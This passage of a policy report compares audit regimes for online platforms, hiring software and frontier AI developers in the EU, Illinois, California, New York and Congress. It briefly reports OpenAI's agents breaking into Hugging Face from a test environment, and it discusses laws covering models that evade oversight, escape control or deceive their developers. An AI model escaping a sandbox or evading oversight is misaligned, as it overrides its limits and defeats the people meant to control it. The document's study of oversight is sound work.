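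But the fall in negative opinions is weaker evidence than it looks. KPMG's three percentages add up to 100, so they leave out the duties that auditors declined to judge. Suppose auditors judge 100 duties and give 11 negative opinions. If they decline to judge five of those 11 the next year and nothing else changes, the negative share falls from 11% to 6.3% (6 of 95). The switch at X had this effect on a small scale, although one platform cannot explain the whole decline. The two rounds also covered different groups of platforms.

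Some of the changes may reflect how auditors report rather than how platforms behave. In 2024 Wikipedia was the only service with no negative opinion on any duty, and in 2025 it had the highest share of negative opinions. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

Campaigners who read the platforms' own risk reports saw less progress. ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) found five major gaps after three rounds and doubted that the reports would bring meaningful accountability. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a study of the risks to elections and public debate, called for indicators that would let outsiders check whether the platforms' safeguards work. Without them, an auditor can confirm that a safeguard exists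 but has little basis for saying it reduces harm.

The evidence therefore supports the defenders on routine duties and the critics on systemic risks. Platforms are getting better at publishing complete figures and keeping proper records, and the audits probably helped. On systemic risks, most auditors have checked whether a platform followed a process, and this has changed little over two rounds of audits. "Audit-washing" is too strong a term for the EU reports, most of which reach a negative overall conclusion. It fits New York somewhat better, because applicants there see mainly the favourable results. Even so, the main problem in New York is that most employers have published no audit.

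### What went wrong, and whose fault it was

The EU comparison makes it fairly clear that New York's shortage of audits comes mainly from the law's scope. The Commission names each platform, so all 19 of the first group published a report, and anyone could see that Temu's and XNXX's were missing a year later. In New York nobody has a list of the employers that should have published, so a missing audit goes unnoticed. The city could fix this by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses software to assess candidates and, if it claims an exemption, why.

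Auditors gave weak opinions on systemic risk mainly because they lacked criteria. They failed platforms most often where the law specified what to check. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and by 2026 most companies were comparing their procedures with them. Similar guidelines on other risks would give auditors a firmer basis for a negative opinion. But FTI had already failed Pornhub on protecting minors in 2025, when the guidelines were new, so an auditor willing to interpret the law can reach a negative opinion without them.

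It is harder to attribute the content of any single report to payment. X paid FTI, just as Meta paid EY, and FTI's report was still critical. Payment had its effect a year later, when X was able to replace FTI with a firm whose policy was to give no opinion. This is only one case, but it is what one would expect from the incentives, and other auditors will have noticed it. The EU could let the Commission approve any change of auditor after a negative opinion, or require the new auditor to say whether the faults found earlier remain.

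The regulators' conduct explains much of the rest. New York's department overlooked 17 possible breaches among 32 companies. By the end of 2025, the Commission had not formally challenged the auditors' refusal to judge duties under investigation, although it could easily have issued a public statement. It also declined to assess whether a risk report by X could be released, arguing in part that secrecy protected the purpose of the audit. The European Ombudsman (2026) disagreed with the Commission's general presumption against disclosure because the Act requires platforms to publish such reports.

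The Commission nonetheless continues to rely on audits. After the fine of December 2025, X promised to improve its advertising library and give researchers better access to data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), an independent auditor will check the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations in full. The requirement to carry them out in full is stricter than Article 37, which let X reject FTI's advice. But the Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, judged the audit measures insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to implement it.

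On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week public consultation on how well the Act has worked, including the role outside groups should play in enforcing it. The Commission's review could lead to a rule that replaces the auditors' policy on investigated duties.

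## Audit requirements for developers of the most capable models

A hiring tool assesses thousands of people, so an auditor can count its mistakes. Laws on frontier developers target much rarer harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A regulator has to judge auditors of these developers by the quality of their work, because disasters are too rare to show whose audits are good. Suppose there are six frontier developers, and a regulator wants evidence that each has less than a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. By the formula used earlier for clean chatbot tests, this would take about 300 developer-years without a disaster (3/0.01), or 50 calendar years.

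There are so few developers of the most capable models that a regulator could examine every one of them each year, which would be impossible with employers that use hiring software.

Frontier models can also do damage before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, so a rule that applied only to released models might not cover such an accident. Because few agreed standards exist for judging these models, developers usually write the safety rules that an auditor would check.

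### What the Illinois Act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The bill had passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

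The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test would miss a laboratory that raised billions from investors and trained a very capable model before it sold anything.

From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

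The framework covers "catastrophic" risks, which the Act defines as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A biased hiring model could fall outside this definition even if it harmed millions of people.

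The company must hire an auditor every year from the same date, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties on safety frameworks and disclosure, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have enough authority.

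The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions resemble the secure room that Casper and colleagues proposed. The Act does not specify whether "materials" include the models themselves, and it has no procedure for settling disputes over access. An auditor could reasonably argue that checking a company's test results sometimes means repeating the tests, and the company could reply that its records are enough.

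The independence rules are fairly limited. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest but need not remove them. The Act does not expressly ban the auditor from consulting for the company, limit how long a company can use the same auditor, or stop the auditor's staff from taking jobs at the company. The EU's rules for platform audits address consulting and how long a company can use the same auditor.

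### Keeping a promise and making a good one

The main limit of the Illinois audit is that the developer writes most of the criteria. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to add safeguards if a model scores above 60% on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. A new model scores 70%. If the developer releases it without the safeguards, the auditor should report a deviation. But the developer could first raise the threshold to 80%. The Act requires the developer to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but not to get anyone's approval. The auditor could then report that the developer had complied, even though the model and its safeguards were the same.

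The auditor could still criticise the change when assessing internal controls, for example if the sales department had asked for it. But the Act does not require the auditor to assess whether 80% is a safe threshold. EY's audit of Facebook had the same limit.

The penalties may also encourage vague frameworks. A company that breaks its own framework violates the Act, so a precise promise creates more legal risk than a loose one. For example, a promise to "test every model for biological risks before release" is easier to break and easier to audit than a promise to "consider appropriate testing." A state could reduce this problem by specifying a few minimum tests or by asking the auditor to assess whether the framework is precise enough to check.

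Even so, a compliance audit has some value. Developers have made detailed safety promises but face commercial pressure to release models quickly, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether developers have kept their promises. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a team skipped a test or that managers overruled a safety decision.

### Where the state stands

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the Act, and the Attorney General enforces it. Neither has a role in choosing the auditor, approving the scope or checking the work. The company hires the auditor, receives the report and decides what to redact. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and the redacted report, and send the redacted report to both authorities.

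The Act lets the authorities ask for access to the report, but again only "with redactions". Lawmakers exempted the full report and the auditor's working papers from freedom of information requests, so they apparently expected that the state might sometimes obtain these, perhaps through a lawsuit. In Britain, by contrast, the FCA can ask an expert for working papers and drafts. The Illinois authorities are closer to a regulator that only receives reports, although the Attorney General can sue.

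A company that skips the audit, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. That fine may also be less than the price of the audit, since the FCA's expert reviews cost an average of £2.5 million. On those figures alone, a company might save money by skipping its first audit, but the publicity could cost it far more than the fine.

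The Act sets no penalty for the auditor and, unlike California's law on companion chatbots, does not require the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury. A careless auditor could still face a lawsuit from the client or damage to its reputation.

Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practices. Showing regulators these gaps is one of the main reasons for the public to want audits. The firm also suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. If companies route much of the evidence through their lawyers, auditors may have more trouble getting it.

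### Whether anyone can do the audits

Critics object that Illinois has required audits of AI developers when no profession exists to perform them. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in the accounting trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, praises the law but says it leaves open who will do the audits. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. Accountants have general standards for gathering evidence and forming an opinion, but these do not cover how to test whether a model will help with biological weapons.

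Auditors' qualifications may be a bigger problem than their number. If ten developers each needed a team of ten for four months, the audits would take 400 person-months, or about 33 people working for a year. The few hundred specialists that Brundage and colleagues counted could cover this, even if conflicts of interest ruled out many of them. But these specialists have little experience of checking a large company's internal controls, which the Act requires and accountants do routinely.

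The obvious solution is a joint team, which the Act allows because it accepts auditors that have experience contracting with technical experts instead of employing them. But an accounting firm could end up leading the audit and keeping the technical part small, as in the EU's platform audits.

Illinois lawmakers partly answered the objection by allowing more time. According to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, they moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, and clarified the auditor's qualifications and the content of the audit after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns. California's criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) will not help much with the first round of audits, because they are due on 1 January 2028, the same day the Illinois duty begins.

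The first Illinois audit reports will probably vary in quality. Delaying the audits might not improve them, because auditors learn how to examine a company's controls by examining them. Illinois would do more good by comparing the first reports closely and telling auditors which methods it considers too weak. The European Commission was slow to do this for the platform audits.

### Disclosure in California and New York

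California considered requiring audits before Illinois did. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law he signed in 2025, SB 53, makes them publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Cooley notes that neither law requires an audit.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Governments know too little to write detailed rules, but could leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The report treats the law as a first step and says California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation.

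Checks on whether developers comply have been weaker than the rules themselves. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

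The Illinois definition of a reportable incident could leave similar doubt. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it may not cover an intrusion that hurts nobody. An audit can help because the auditor can ask how the company handled every escape from a test environment, whether or not the law required a report.

### The EU's code and the Commission's own power

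The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, focuses outside review more on the model than on the company. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control.

The code allows two main exceptions to outside testing. A developer can skip the tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception handles the shortage of auditors more realistically than the Illinois Act, which makes no exception. It is also easier to abuse, because a developer that offers evaluators little time or access may find that no qualified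 one accepts.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code appeared. Companies that don't sign must still meet the duties in the AI Act, but can show compliance in other ways.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or more deeply, including to its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million, roughly a hundred times the maximum fine in Illinois for a repeat violation.

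Under this power, the evaluator answers to the Commission, and the developer cannot choose a more lenient one. But evaluations happen only when the Commission decides a model needs one, not every year. The Commission also needs enough engineers to set the questions and understand the answers.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says it would license independent verification organizations to judge whether each very large developer's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, the auditor would have to consider whether 80% was a safe threshold as well as whether the developer kept to it.

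Judging whether a framework is adequate is much harder. If experts disagree about the threshold, two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions, and the developer would prefer the more permissive auditor. Licensing gives the government some protection, because it could withdraw the licence of an auditor that approved plainly inadequate frameworks, but the government would need its own experts to recognise such frameworks.

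The bill would create an emergency power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk.

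The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill develops one part of the draft Great American AI Act published in June, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Two other federal proposals are at an earlier stage. One is a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. Anthropic would be among the companies audited under the bill. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause overriding some state laws. Without licences, small evaluators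 could start work more easily, but the government would have no simple way to remove a bad one.

On 19 November three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which one of them said would bring in "an outside set of eyes". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the Act as a minimum that states could exceed. The members were still seeking advice on the text.

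Under the Illinois Act, if Congress required equivalent audits and incident reports, the state agency could let developers comply with Illinois law by following the federal rules. This would spare developers a second audit of the same framework. The provision also gives states some influence if the federal law is weak, because Illinois would not have to accept it as equivalent.

### Evaluators assigned by the state

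On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. Under the bill, the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, even if it had no revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure.

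Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a serious incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

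If the state assigned evaluators, a developer could not replace a critical one the way X replaced FTI. State assignment was also part of the reform that reduced false reports in Gujarat. An evaluator who works inside the company can see decisions as people make them, instead of having to reconstruct them from records as a yearly auditor does.

Evaluators who share an office with engineers for years may come to see problems as the engineers do. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners in the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. California could rotate the evaluators, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

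Under a second bill, SB 27, developers would report each month how they divided their computing power between research, serving customers and reducing risks, and an independent verifier would check the figures. The state could then limit the share used for frontier research. Checking these figures is closer to ordinary accounting than testing for dangerous capabilities is, because the verifier can compare them with records of what the machines did. Classification is the difficult part, since a developer could label an experiment as safety research when its main purpose was to make a model more capable.

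The state's Attorney General supports both bills. Mowshowitz reports that they implement, and in places exceed, recommendations from a study by the Newsom administration. He strongly endorses AB 1 but expects lawmakers to fix technical problems in it. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign the bills if they pass. A federal law like the FRONTIER Act could block parts of both.

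### What developers accept and what others want

Developers already accept some outside assessments that go deeper than any American law requires, such as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and the tests of OpenAI's internal monitoring. But the developer chooses the assessor and must agree to the question being studied. Apollo Research's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its project shows how little an assessor can do if the developer changes its mind.

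More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). The signatories would benefit from more demand for their work, but a common standard on access would also help them refuse assessments too narrow to be useful.

Illinois's "reasonably necessary" test is compatible with the Frontier Model Forum's wish to give assessors only the information they need, so the Forum's members will probably interpret the test narrowly. AVERI takes nearly the opposite approach. Its leader, Brundage, and his co-authors want auditors to examine the whole company, including its unreleased systems. An auditor cannot know in advance which document will reveal a problem, so AVERI has the better argument about what auditors should be able to request.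 The Forum's concern about leaks is a good reason to control how auditors inspect the material.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is more cautious about what any assessor can conclude. Its doubts about how reliable evaluations are form a stronger objection to the FRONTIER Act, which requires a judgement on whether a framework is adequate, than to Illinois's audit requirement, which is mostly about whether a company did what it said. These doubts also suggest that a law should make auditors publish their methods and uncertainties, so that others can see how much a favourable opinion depends on a doubtful test.

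### The assurance each arrangement could reach

The table gives estimates of the highest AI Assurance Level (AAL) each arrangement could reach, on the four-level scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues. These estimates are judgements based on the published terms. No auditor has yet completed an audit under the Illinois Act, and the bills may change.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Main question | Highest plausible level |
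|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No audit required | What does the company disclose? | None |
| Voluntary assessments | The developer | Whatever the two sides agree | AAL-1, with parts of AAL-2 |
| EU code of practice | The developer | How risky is the model? | AAL-1 |
| Evaluation by the European Commission | The Commission | Does the model comply, or pose a systemic risk? | AAL-2, if the Commission uses its full powers |
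| Illinois Act | The developer | Did the company follow the Act and its own framework? | AAL-1 from documents, AAL-2 with access to models and staff |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably the developer, from licensed auditors | Is the framework adequate? | AAL-2 |
| AB 1 (bill) | The state | Is the company managing its risks? | AAL-2, and perhaps AAL-3 after several years |

A higher level of assurance does not make up for an audit's narrow scope. An Illinois auditor could have moderate assurance that a company followed its framework and still know little about whether its latest model was dangerous. An evaluator under the EU code might learn more about that model in three weeks, but nothing about the company's other projects.

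AB 1 is the only proposal here that could plausibly approach AAL-3, because that level requires years of continuous access. Whether it reaches that level depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and whether the state can find enough of them. None of these arrangements would reach AAL-4, because a company could still train a model in secret. Verified records of computing power, like those in SB 27, would make this harder.
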